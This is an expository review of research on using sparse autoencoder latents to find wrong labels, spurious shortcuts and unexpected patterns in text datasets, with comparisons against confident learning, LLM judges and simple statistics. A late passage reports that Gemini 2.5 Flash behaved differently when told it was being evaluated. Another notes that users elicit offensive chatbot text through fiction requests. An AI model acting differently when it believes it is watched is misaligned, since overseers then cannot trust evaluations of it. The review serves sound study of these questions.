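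Subhash and Josh attribute this to overfitting. Logistic regression has a separate weight for each of the roughly 3,500 numbers in the activation, so it can learn to reproduce even the wrong labels. A classifier with one latent has almost no weights to adjust. The explanation is plausible, but when the researchers flipped labels at random across many datasets, SAE probes had no such advantage.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because a prediction about a mislabelled sentence is right whenever it contradicts the label. A classifier that reproduced every CoLA label would score zero on these sentences, and a coin toss would score 50%. Someone checking a dataset also needs to know how often the latent contradicts correct labels.

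Suppose the latent is right on 75% of 1,000 sentences overall, and on 60% of the 250 mislabelled ones. The 60% is an invented figure, but it allows us to fill in the rest:

| | Latent contradicts label | Latent agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong (250) | 150 | 100 |
| Label right (750) | 150 | 600 |

The latent is wrong on 20% of the correctly labelled sentences. Of the 300 sentences it flags, only half are mislabelled. This is still twice the rate expected from reading sentences at random, where one in four would be mislabelled.

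The answer would be one half even if we had picked a different figure from 60%. Let $m$ be the share of labels that are wrong, $T$ the share of all sentences that a classifier flags correctly, and $F$ the share that it flags wrongly. Its accuracy is then

$$a = (1 - m) - F + T$$

The original labels have an accuracy of $1 - m$. If a classifier is exactly as accurate as the labels, $F$ and $T$ must be equal, so half of its flags are false alarms, and automatically replacing every flagged label would break as many labels as it fixed. This applies to logistic regression too. The single latent finds more of the errors because it contradicts more labels, but its flags aren't noticeably more reliable.

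These figures cover every flag, strong or weak. Reading the strongest activations first should give better results, and the vote counted all five of the top sentences as errors. But a person still has to check them, because even a strong activation can be a false alarm, as with the Gilgamesh sentence.

### Logistic regression found similar sentences

The blog post presented CoLA as a success for SAEs. Before publishing the full paper, the researchers tried the same search with logistic regression. They looked at the sentences labelled acceptable that the regression rated most likely to be unacceptable. The top five included "Rub the cloth on the baby torn", "In front of them happen", "Susan hopes herself to sleep" and the sentence about tobacco. These are at least as convincing as the latent's top five, so an SAE wasn't needed to suspect that some CoLA labels were wrong.

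In 2025, Subhash and Josh withdrew much of their earlier optimism in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, writing that latents had only made the problems more obvious. They did find latents considerably easier to work with, because public tools such as Neuronpedia already show which texts activate each one. But this convenience doesn't mean that latents find errors that other methods miss.

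### Confident learning

Methods for finding wrong labels are older than SAEs. In confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, assembled from earlier ideas, the suspects come from an ordinary classifier trained on the imperfect labels:

1. Split the data into parts and train a classifier several times, leaving out a different part each time. Use each classifier to predict class probabilities for the part it didn't see.
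2. For each class $j$, compute a threshold $t_j$, which is the average probability of class $j$ among the examples labelled $j$.
3. If an example has another label but its probability for class $j$ is at least $t_j$, count it as a suspected member of class $j$. If several classes pass their thresholds, including the example's own label, choose the most probable one.

In symbols, the threshold is

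$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j \mid x)$$

where $X_j$ is the set of examples labelled $j$ and $\hat{p}(j \mid x)$ is the predicted probability of class $j$ for example $x$.

The thresholds matter when one class is more common than the other. A classifier trained on CoLA might tend to give "acceptable" higher probabilities, with a threshold of 0.85 for that class and 0.45 for "unacceptable". If it gives a sentence labelled acceptable a probability of 0.52 for acceptable and 0.48 for unacceptable, the sentence passes only the threshold for unacceptable. It therefore becomes a suspected label error, even though the existing label has the slightly higher probability.

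Confident learning also estimates how many examples of each class carry each wrong label. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 images of missiles had the label "projectile". The method assumes that the chance of a given wrong label depends only on the true class. Images of missiles may be more likely to be labelled "projectile" than images of bathtubs, but the method treats every image of a missile as equally likely to get that label.

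Confident learning works very well on some datasets. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested it on versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, that had human or artificial label errors. Confident learning separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of at least 0.967. This isn't comparable with the 0.76 for the CoLA latent, because the 0.76 measures how well the latent predicts the original labels, not how well it finds errors in them.

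Confident learning did much worse on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed every label and found 11.8% of those in the test set wrong or doubtful. They also ran confident learning with eleven different classifiers. Depending on the classifier, 40% to 57% of the flagged pages had a bad label, but the flags covered only 10.5% to 22.8% of all the bad labels. Flagging every page where the classifier's prediction differed from the label found more, 23.5% to 38.4%, with similar precision.

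Many of the errors in RVL-CDIP follow a pattern. In the whole collection, 3,253 documents labelled as letters were really memos. A classifier trained on these labels can learn to call this kind of memo a letter, and then fail to flag others like it. Holding out part of the data during training doesn't help, because the rest contains the same mistake. Of the eleven classifiers, the one that was most accurate on the original labels also found the smallest share of the wrong labels.

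In theory, a latent should have an advantage in finding wrong labels, because the SAE wasn't trained on the dataset's labels and so can't have learned their errors. A researcher who uses those labels to choose the latent may still choose a bad one, though. RVL-CDIP would make a good test, but no published work appears to compare SAE latents with confident learning on the same wrong labels. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, found that no method was best in every setting, but they deliberately excluded methods that use outside data, which rules out an SAE trained on other text.

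### Asking language models directly

A newer alternative is to use language models' own answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) flagged benchmark questions that different models answered in suspicious patterns. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of unflagged questions. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used language models to direct human reviewers to likely errors in two datasets of translations from English into formal logic. About 42% of the items examined had annotation errors, and models scored 11 to 23 percentage points higher after the corrections.

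For CoLA, this would mean giving the three judges all 10,657 sentences and reading the ones where they disagree with the label. This needs no SAE, and the judges can use a written definition of acceptability, which a latent cannot. The judges may still be wrong about rare constructions.

### Finding groups of suspicious labels

Latents may be more useful for finding groups of suspicious examples that have something in common. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) is a precedent from image models. It sorted ImageNet photos by neurons that respond to incidental cues, such as the water around an otter. Classifiers did better in most classes when these cues were present, but in some classes they did worse, and there the photos with the strongest cues were often mislabelled or showed several objects.

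Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, use an SAE trained on the activations of a news classifier. For each of 6,144 latents, their tool computes how often the classifier's prediction differs from the label on the articles where the latent fires. A user can also search for a specific conflict, such as articles labelled "Sci/Tech" that the classifier puts under "Business". A high rate of disagreement might mean that the annotators consistently put one kind of story in the wrong section, or that the classifier misclassifies that kind of story.

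Five PhD students tried the tool for half an hour each. Some found latents with high error rates but could not tell whether the classifier or the label was wrong, because the tool showed only a few words around each activation. A reviewer needs the whole text and a definition of each class. RVL-CDIP came without definitions, so Larson and Leach had to write criteria for all 16 categories before they could call any label wrong.

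## Can latents find shortcuts that a classifier would learn?

A classifier can learn the wrong thing from a dataset even if every label is correct. If the harmful requests in a training set all happen to be long and the harmless ones short, a classifier can score well just by measuring length. Length is then a shortcut, or spurious correlation, because it predicts the label in this dataset but has nothing to do with what the label means.

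### Why a good test score doesn't rule out a shortcut

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, sort the patterns a probe can learn into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is specific to the training examples, so a probe that relies on it does badly on the test set. A spurious correlation holds in the test set but not in data from elsewhere, while true signal holds in both. A random split leaves the same spurious correlations in the training and test sets, so a classifier that relies on such a shortcut still gets a good test score.

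For example, suppose 82% of the AI-written texts in a dataset end in a full stop, but only 18% of the human-written ones do. A classifier that uses only the last character is right 82% of the time, in both training and testing. If a teacher then runs it on essays that all end in a full stop, it labels every one as AI-written.

How well a shortcut can do on its own depends on how much more often it occurs in one class. If a tag fires in a share $p$ of one class and a share $q$ of the other, then

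$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p - q}{2}$$

because a tie between two documents counts as half. In the example, this gives 0.5 + 0.64/2 = 0.82.

*UNMASK* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in text classifiers, has a formal definition. An attribute $a$, such as ending in a full stop, is spuriously correlated with a label $y$ if, in the training data,

$$P(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P(Y = y)$$

This criterion is too broad to use on its own because true signals also satisfy it. For example, the phrase "claim your prize" makes a message more likely to be spam. To tell shortcuts from true signals, someone has to know what the label is supposed to mean and what the attribute is, so readable latents might help. *UNMASK* also separates finding a pattern in the data from testing whether a trained classifier relies on it, since a classifier may use only some of the shortcuts in the data.

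### Full stops in AI-written text

Kantamneni and colleagues found a real shortcut of this kind in a dataset for distinguishing text written by ChatGPT-3.5 from text written by people. Latent 105150 separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82. Its automatic label was "statistical or numerical data and measurements", but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. So the researchers checked the last token of every text and found that AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and human-written ones in a space.

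They could see this because they used only the activation at the last token. If they had taken the maximum over all tokens, a latent for full stops would have fired on nearly every text in both classes. So it makes sense to rank latents both ways when looking for shortcuts.

Kantamneni and colleagues don't report fixing the dataset, although trimming the end of each text would be easy. Logistic regression on the last-token activations reached an AUC of 0.975, so the classes probably differ in other ways too. Without retraining on trimmed texts, we can't tell how much of that AUC comes from the shortcut.

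The search also found other possible shortcuts. Latent 106376 has a label about mathematical and programming notation, but it seems to track text length. It identified each of three news categories with an AUC of about 0.99. If each task compares one category with all the others, real differences in length can't explain this, because only one category can have the longest texts and only one the shortest, which leaves the third in between. Whoever built these tasks probably prepared the positive and negative examples differently.

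Another latent distinguished headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.78, but its label describes only strings of numbers. The latent could be a shortcut or have another wrong label.

### Questions among the harmless requests

Smith and colleagues were training probes to recognise requests with harmful intent. Their harmful examples came from HarmBench, a set of requests for testing whether chatbots refuse, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. One of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. Every harmful example was an instruction, so only Alpaca contained questions. They also found other differences in formatting, such as some texts ending in brackets.

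A probe trained on this data could have learned to classify questions as safe. To prevent this, Smith and colleagues standardised the formatting of both datasets before the main experiments. This helped both the SAE probes and the ordinary linear probes, and the linear probes then outperformed the SAE probes. The researchers presume that the linear probes would otherwise have learned the shortcuts and done worse on new kinds of request. But they give no scores for the uncleaned data, so we don't know how much the shortcuts would have reduced performance.

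Standardising punctuation may not be enough to remove this kind of shortcut. "What is the capital of Peru" is still a question without its question mark, and a probe can detect that from the wording. Adding harmful questions to the data would more thoroughly break the link between questions and the harmless label.

### Academic formatting in synthetic requests

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic describe a similar discovery in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024). They trained classifiers on synthetic data to flag dangerous biology requests. In the classifiers built on latents, a latent for academic formatting instructions often had a large negative coefficient, so such instructions counted as evidence that a request was harmless.

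An answer's format seems to have little to do with whether the request is dangerous, so the researchers checked where the latent fired. In three of their synthetic datasets, it fired on 10% to 15% of the examples, a large majority of which were harmless.

They then set the latent to zero and retrained the classifier. Its scores fell on most of the synthetic datasets but stayed about the same on a dataset of human-written requests. We would expect this if the pattern came from how the synthetic data was generated. The repair therefore made the classifier look worse on most of the tests, and anyone judging it by the usual test score would have undone it.

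Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat these results as preliminary. They also acknowledge that a language model could reasonably associate an academic style with innocent purposes. The association holds in their training data, but a classifier that relies on it won't generalise well.

### Would simpler methods have found them?

For the full stops, a simpler method did work. Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary logistic regression classifier for the same dataset over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large general collection of text, and listed the tokens with the highest average scores. The list includes a marker for the start of a text and the letter Q, but most of it is punctuation, such as a full stop next to a quotation mark. Anyone who saw this list would have had good reason to check the punctuation in the dataset. However, Kantamneni and colleagues made the list after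 the latent had already shown them what to look for, which makes such a list easier to interpret.

Smith and colleagues were unsure whether they would have noticed the question marks if they had used only linear probes and had not read through the data. But they also wrote that running a probe over other text would probably have worked, given more time. So their doubt is about what researchers would do in practice. Researchers have no reason to investigate a probe with an excellent test score, but they would read a list of the top latents anyway.

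The evidence from Anthropic is more favourable to latents. In a further test of which patterns the classifiers relied on, Bricken and colleagues found that candidates identified through latents were more informative than those identified through raw activations. But they did not compare latents with running a whole classifier over other text, the method that worked for the full stops.

In theory, latents have one advantage over scoring tokens with a classifier. A classifier gives each token a single score that combines everything it has learned, so a strong shortcut can hide several weaker ones. A ranking of latents lists them separately. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test whether such a ranking leads to more discoveries.

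Counting words and characters takes even less computation. Bricken and colleagues reasonably object that word counts miss high-level abstractions, but the shortcuts in the other two datasets weren't abstract. A classifier based on counts of words and punctuation marks would have given question marks a large weight, even if nobody had suspected them beforehand. It might have missed the full stops, because ordinary counts ignore a character's position, but a table of each text's final character would have revealed them.

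### Unfinished solutions in reasoning data

In one recent case, simple text statistics revealed a problem that the latents did not. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, looked for latents for good reasoning. They selected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts a problem many times and gets a numerical reward for each attempt. They then ran Llama 3.1 8B over the solutions and trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the activations.

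The silhouette score measures how well the latents separate the two groups. It is close to 1 when the groups form tight clusters far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.005 with all the latents. It rose to 0.79 with only the latents that individually separated the groups, after they were projected onto a simpler map.

The higher score is much less impressive than it looks, because they selected the latents for the same property they then measured. They also tried an SAE that other researchers had trained on ordinary text, and none of its latents passed the same selection threshold.

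Next, they tried to separate the groups without an SAE, using a classifier based on counts of words and short phrases. Its AUC was 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts. "Final answer" and "therefore" were among the phrases most typical of high-reward solutions. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% put a box around an answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. By the formula above, the box alone gives an AUC of 0.65. Combining it with the solution's length and whether the reasoning section ended properly gave 0.70.

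Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the latents mostly separate complete solutions from incomplete ones, rather than good reasoning from bad. This slightly overstates their results. The 0.70 has a margin of 0.20 either way, and the results come from single runs on a small dataset. The word-count classifier still scored 0.83 after they deleted the words and markers that indicate an answer, so the groups must also differ in other ways, perhaps in the kinds of problem they contain.

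Completeness is a good predictor of the reward, since a solution with no answer is unlikely to earn much. But it becomes a shortcut when someone treats the reward as a measure of reasoning.

The latents themselves gave little hint of this. Nagilla and colleagues describe two of them in detail. One responds to symbolic mathematics and the other to words such as "formula" and "remember". Both seem related to reasoning, and neither suggests missing answers. A researcher who relied on the labels alone could easily have reported a discovery about reasoning.

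### When is a formatting habit a shortcut?

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) also studied AI-written text, with much more data. They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to detect AI-written text and trained SAEs on its activations. They then discarded latents whose labels had low fidelity and fitted a logistic regression to the rest. The resulting detector can list the latents that most influenced each decision, along with their labels.

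One of their datasets contains about 106,000 human-written peer reviews from two machine learning conferences, paired with AI-written reviews. Every detector they trained was almost perfect on held-out reviews, including a simple one based on grammar and punctuation. This made them suspect that something in the data was making the task too easy. These are some of the most influential latents they found:

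| What the latent responds to | Human-written reviews | AI-written reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Colons after bold section headers | 11 | 54,293 |
| An opening square bracket in a list | 7 | 22,541 |
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "Seem" or "seems" in an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| A closing bracket followed by a full stop | 45,779 | 30 |

When the latent for colons after headers fires, it roughly doubles the detector's odds that a review is AI-written. The researchers had tried to prevent shortcuts like this by formatting the section names in conference reviews as identical bold headers in both classes, so that the detectors would rely more on substance. But those headers had no colons, so the colons the latent fired on were probably in the text that the AI models had written.

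Kantamneni and colleagues considered their punctuation latent spurious because it had nothing to do with the content of the texts. Dugan and colleagues argue against always excluding formatting, because if AI models consistently format text in a certain way, there is good reason for a detector to use it.

Both positions make sense for the data in question. A space at the end of a text probably reflects how someone collected it, and would disappear if another person copied the same text. Bold headers with colons may be a real habit of the model, but other models might not share it, and a user could easily ask for plain text. The important question is whether the pattern also holds in data from other sources.

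Dugan and colleagues tested this with detectors for general text. The fine-tuned neural detector's AUC fell from 0.998 on data similar to the training data to 0.856 on a different test set. The AUC of a classifier built on latents from Gemma without fine-tuning fell only from 0.971 to 0.942. At first sight, this suggests that the latent classifier relies less on shortcuts.

Yet the most influential latents in that classifier include ones for HTML code and software licences, which seem to indicate where a text came from rather than who wrote it. Dugan and colleagues note that the training and test data share several sources, including Wikipedia and scientific papers. A classifier could therefore use a text's source as a shortcut and still do well even on this test.

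### Cleaning the data or switching off latents

Cleaning the data protects every classifier later trained on it, including those that don't use an SAE. But some shortcuts are hard to remove. If all the nurses in a collection of biographies are women and all the professors are men, a classifier can learn gender instead of profession, and the training data has no male nurses or female professors to correct the error.

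Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built a dataset like this to test a method called SHIFT. It leaves the data as it is and switches off latents inside the model:

1. Train a classifier on the biased data.
2. Estimate how much each latent affects its predictions.
3. Read texts that activate the most important latents, and pick out the latents that are irrelevant to the task.
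4. Set those latents to zero.
5. If accuracy has suffered, retrain the classifier on the same data with those latents still switched off.

Switching off every latent in turn to measure its effect would be slow. A faster approximation uses the gradient, which describes how quickly the classifier's loss $m$ changes as the latent's value $z_i$ changes:

$$\text{effect}_i \approx -z_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

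The loss is low when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability, so a large positive effect means switching off the latent would make the classifier worse on the training data. The formula would be exact if the loss changed linearly as the latent went to zero. It usually doesn't, so Marks and colleagues used gradients from ten points along the way.

This estimate shows whether the classifier relies on a latent, which a comparison of firing frequencies cannot do. SAEfarer, a tool by Kerrigan and colleagues, plots a latent's activation against the classifier's predicted probability for each class. It also lets users type in their own text to see whether the latent fires. The tool provides weaker evidence of reliance than the estimate does, because a latent's activation can rise and fall with the predictions without affecting them.

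In the biography test, 67 latents had a large enough effect to examine. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, including latents that promote words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on biographies with equal numbers of male and female nurses and professors:

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
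| 55 neurons switched off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The third column shows how often the prediction matches the person's gender, which should be about 50%. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups. SHIFT with retraining did almost as well as training on balanced data. It also did much better than switching off neurons, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose which neurons to switch off. They needed that data because they could interpret hardly any of the neurons.

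But the test was too easy to show that SHIFT is needed. A few words, such as "she" and "his", make the gender of the person in a biography obvious. Switching off only ten latents at the embedding layer, where the model represents each token without context, gives 85.6% accuracy, with 72.3% for the worst group. That is close to the result of switching off all 55 latents.

An even simpler repair is to delete gendered pronouns and titles from the biographies and train an ordinary probe on the remaining text. With an early layer, the probe reaches 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group. At the layer that Marks and colleagues used, accuracy is 86.5%. So cleaning worked about as well as SHIFT, even in a dataset designed to make cleaning look impossible. Switching off latents may still be useful for shortcuts that can't be removed by deleting words, but this test gives little evidence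 about those.

SHIFT also depends on someone judging correctly which latents are irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's o1, make a similar judgement. For each of three tasks, o1 ranked eight latents by relevance based on their labels, and the researchers removed the lowest-ranked ones from an SAE probe. On data unlike the training data, this improved the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but did not help on the third. These gains were small compared with how much the probes' performance dropped on the unfamiliar data, so shortcuts were probably not the main cause of the drop.

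o1's ranking was also unreliable. In a task about recognising the phrase "living room", it ranked a latent for laboratory equipment last. That seems sensible, but on the unfamiliar test data this latent had a slightly higher AUC than the one for living rooms (0.648 against 0.640). The laboratory latent's label may be wrong, or the test data may contain its own shortcut.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes dealing with shortcuts during training. It assumes that the shortcut and the task were unrelated in the pretraining data, so learning to link them produces a larger gradient, which should make the shortcut detectable without labels for it. This might work for an arbitrary shortcut such as a trailing space. It seems less suited to Anthropic's academic formatting, because the model may have associated that style with harmless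 requests before fine-tuning.

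## What can latents find in text that has no labels?

Wrong labels and shortcuts can only exist in labelled data. Most text has no labels, including most of the web pages that language models learn from and the answers they write. Jiang and colleagues looked for patterns in unlabelled text, using Llama 3.3 70B as the reader model and its SAE of 65,536 latents. They searched for concepts that occur together unexpectedly, compared collections, grouped documents, and retrieved documents with a given property. They began each task with data where they could check the answer.

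### Planting odd correlations

To test the search for unexpected pairs of latents, Jiang and colleagues had a language model write texts with unusual combinations of properties: Croatian with lots of emojis, baseball rules explained in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. They mixed ten such texts with 990 ordinary documents from the Pile, ranked pairs of latents by NPMI, and dropped pairs whose latents had similar labels. The remaining pairs included ones that matched the planted combinations.

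For comparison, they gave a language model the same texts in ten different orders and asked each time for up to ten correlations. The model listed a planted combination for some orders but not others, even on the setting that makes its output most predictable.

A larger test with 10,000 texts shows how much depends on the number of planted texts. The language model couldn't read everything at once, so it worked through ten batches of 1,000. This is the number of batches in which it noticed each combination:

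| Planted combination | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 | 3 | 6 |

At 0.2%, a batch contains about two planted texts, which is hardly enough to show a pattern. The SAE method counts across all 10,000 texts, so it has about 20 to work with. Tags have this advantage because the reader model can process documents one at a time and the researcher can add up the counts afterwards.

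In another respect, the test favoured the SAE method. The language model could make only ten suggestions per batch, while the list of latent pairs had no limit. The researchers also searched that list for pairs whose labels contained keywords for the planted texts, such as "slang" in one label and "baseball" in the other. Someone who didn't know the answer would have to notice these pairs among all the others, and the relevant pairs made up a smaller share of the list when the planted texts were rarer.

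The results also depended on the reader model and dictionary. With Gemma 2 2B and about 65,000 latents, the researchers recovered some of the combinations, but with much more noise. With 16,000 latents they recovered none, and no latent in that dictionary had a label containing "Croatian" or "Slavic".

### Internet comments and the Pile

Jiang and colleagues then searched 5,000 comments from CivilComments, a collection of internet comments with toxicity ratings, without using the ratings. Latents for offensive language fired unusually often in the same comments as latents for race, gender and religion. A toxicity filter trained on these comments could therefore learn to treat any mention of a religion as a sign of abuse.

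NPMI is symmetric, so it can't be used to judge how serious that danger is. It doesn't distinguish "most offensive comments mention religion" from "most comments that mention religion are offensive", and the second would be the bigger problem for a filter. Telling them apart requires computing each conditional frequency separately.

The latent labels also needed a lot of interpretation. The team's earlier blog post, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, mentions that 537 latents share the label "Offensive request from the user", and that a latent labeled as being about black holes just fires on the word "black". So the researchers read the comments behind the top pairs and wrote broader hypotheses, such as a link between offensive content and religion. An LLM judge then checked the comments for each concept and confirmed most of the links.

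In 5,000 documents from the Pile, question-and-answer latents occurred with software latents, and biography latents occurred with latents for category lists. The researchers read the documents and found that the first pair came from discussions in the style of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the second from Wikipedia articles that include their category tags. Both sites are known to be major sources of the Pile, so these results confirm that the method works but aren't discoveries. The language-model baseline also proposed the link between programming and question-and-answer text several times.

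Even so, when the LLM judge checked each concept separately, pairs from the SAE generally had a higher NPMI than those proposed by the language model or by a topic model, an older statistical method that groups words into subjects. Some of the language model's suggestions were wrong. For example, it proposed a link in CivilComments between Russian interference in elections and criticism of media bias, but the judge found no comment in its sample that contained both.

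The blog post describes another search of 5,000 chatbot answers. Latents for offensive content occurred together with latents for storytelling, which suggests that some users get offensive text out of chatbots by asking for fiction. The judge confirmed the link, but it was not very strong.

### "I hope it is correct"

The most useful case concerns Tulu-3, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. It can also learn accidental links between prompts and answers, such as answering one kind of prompt with a particular phrase.

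Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 of Tulu-3's training examples and tagged the prompts and answers separately with latents. They then looked for pairs with one latent in the prompt and the other in the answer. Prompt latents for maths, lists and LaTeX (a notation for typesetting formulas) tended to occur with answer latents for "hope". When the researchers read the examples, they found that many answers to maths prompts contained the sentence "I hope it is correct".

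They traced the sentence to the paper that describes how the dataset was made. The developers had used another language model to write these answers and had told it, in the formatting instructions, to include the sentence. It is unclear whether they wanted Tulu-3 to learn it.

The researchers next asked what in a prompt would trigger the sentence. Maths prompts in the dataset also tended to share other properties. By comparing different parts of the dataset, the researchers found five candidate triggers, and they first checked that prompts whose answers contained the sentence had these properties. But the training data alone couldn't show which of them affected the model, because they often occurred together.

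To separate them, the researchers had a language model write new prompts that varied:

- the type of question, including maths and coding
- the layout, with several numbered parts, a single part, or a single part that presents its information as a list
- the characters, with a named person, an unnamed person, or nobody

They gave these prompts to Tulu-3 and to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's fine-tuned version of the same base model. Only Tulu-3 wrote the sentence. Problems with several parts and a character triggered it most clearly, and this carried over to some coding questions. Single-part problems without a character triggered it less. So besides learning to end maths answers with the sentence, Tulu-3 had linked it to numbered parts and characters, which have nothing to do with whether an answer is right.

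Whether the model writes "I hope it is correct" depends partly on how the question is laid out, so the sentence isn't necessarily a sign of doubt. Removing it from the training answers would be easy, and retraining the model without it would have given the most direct proof of the cause, but Jiang and colleagues don't report doing this. The comparison with Meta's version is still good evidence because the two models share a base but not their fine-tuning data.

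The language-model baseline missed this pattern. It read the same 10,000 examples in batches and proposed 100 links, but many were obvious, such as that requests for JSON, a data format, get JSON in return. The researchers did not try a simpler baseline here that would have been stronger, which is to count the most frequently repeated sentences in the answers. This would probably have found "I hope it is correct", though it would not have revealed the connection with lists.

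### Comparing the answers of different models

Sometimes a text's only label is its source. Jiang and colleagues compared ten leading 2025 models' answers to 1,000 chat prompts, first by how often latents fired and then with an LLM judge.

xAI's Grok-4 flagged ambiguity unusually often. Its answers asked for more context or details 46 percentage points more often than those of GPT-5, the next-highest model. One prompt was a riddle about eggs in a carton that ended by asking how many eggs had left the basket. Grok-4's response pointed out that there was no basket, gave three answers (zero, one and seven) for three possible meanings, and invited the user to clarify.

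Other models had more superficial habits. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with phrases like "Of course!" 51 points more often than any other model, and GPT-OSS-120B used tables 38 points more often. A new model trained on an older model's answers may copy such habits, as Tulu-3 copied its sentence.

One of the results may reflect an error in the data. GPT-OSS-120B's answers contained malformed characters 35 percentage points more often than any other model's. The model may have written them, or unusual characters may have been corrupted when the answers were stored or converted. The latents are not enough to determine which happened, but anyone about to train on these answers would want to know about the malformed characters.

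The team also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 coding problems with a system prompt saying that it was being evaluated. The model restated the problem's objective 23 points more often than it did without a system prompt. Telling it that it was deployed in production had a similar effect, making it break problems into steps 18 points more often. Perhaps any system prompt makes the model more methodical, so the first result may not mean that it behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. A neutral system prompt would have been a better control.

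### Were the language-model baselines worse?

The baselines for these comparisons use a language model throughout. It reads the different answers to each prompt and describes how they differ, after which the researchers either have it summarise the descriptions or group them into clusters. The table shows the largest difference that each method found, in percentage points, after checking by the judge:

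| Comparison | SAE | Summarising | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 and nine other models | 46.3 | 17.7 | 46.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B and nine other models | 38.1 | 16.6 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and nine other models | 50.9 | 7.6 | 13.1 |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B | 15.9 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Evaluation prompt and no prompt | 23.4 | 17.1 | 20.0 |
| Deployment prompt and no prompt | 18.2 | 16.4 | 17.7 |

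LLaVA-Next handles images and text, and its language part comes from Vicuna-7B, so the fourth row shows how the extra training changed its writing. The SAE found the largest difference in every row, and its differences were also larger on average. But clustering found almost the same top result for Grok-4, an open invitation to continue the conversation, and came close in three other rows. It did much worse on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it missed how common the "Of course!" openings were and found only a vaguer tendency to start with a friendly remark.

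On data with known differences, the SAE was not clearly better than simply prompting GPT-5. Jiang and colleagues compared film descriptions from one genre with those from other genres, and chatbot answers in a particular tone with ordinary ones. GPT-5 then scored how well each method's description matched the true genre or tone, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). For tones, the SAE scored 0.80 and GPT-5 scored 0.78. For genres, GPT-5 scored higher, 0.90 to 0.75, but it was grading its own answers, and the SAE's descriptions were raw latent labels. If a difference is easy to describe and the data fits in one prompt, asking a language model may well be enough.

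The SAE was cheaper in all three settings, if cost means the number of tokens processed:

| Setting | SAE | Summarising | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each compared with nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Evaluation and deployment prompts | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

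This is where the paper's figure of 2 to 8 times lower cost comes from. The saving is largest in the first row because the reader model processes each answer only once, while the baselines reread the answers for every comparison.

Token counts are only a rough guide to cost, though, because most of the SAE method's tokens went through Llama 3.3 70B while the baselines mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two models have different prices per token. The totals also cover only generating hypotheses, not checking them. Checking ten hypotheses on ten models' answers to 1,000 prompts takes 100,000 judgements, whichever method proposed them.

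### Trends across OpenAI's models

To study how models change over time, Jiang and colleagues gave 1,000 prompts to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. They kept the latents whose frequency rose with every new model, sorted them by the total increase, and relabelled the top 50. According to the judge, each generation gave more nuanced explanations that mention trade-offs or objections. Starting with GPT-4.1, the models also began to offer personalised follow-ups.

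A steady rise isn't strong evidence on its own. Five frequencies can come in 120 orders, so if the order were random, about 500 of the 65,536 latents would rise at every step. Sorting by the size of the increase and checking with a judge help exclude these.

The researchers also looked for trends that appear only with certain prompts. About 70 pairs of prompt and answer latents became more closely linked from one model to the next. The researchers picked one pair to examine, mostly because it interested them. Its labels were about role-play in the prompt and poetic descriptions of nature in the answer. After relabelling, the answer latent seemed to respond to objects and settings described as if they were alive.

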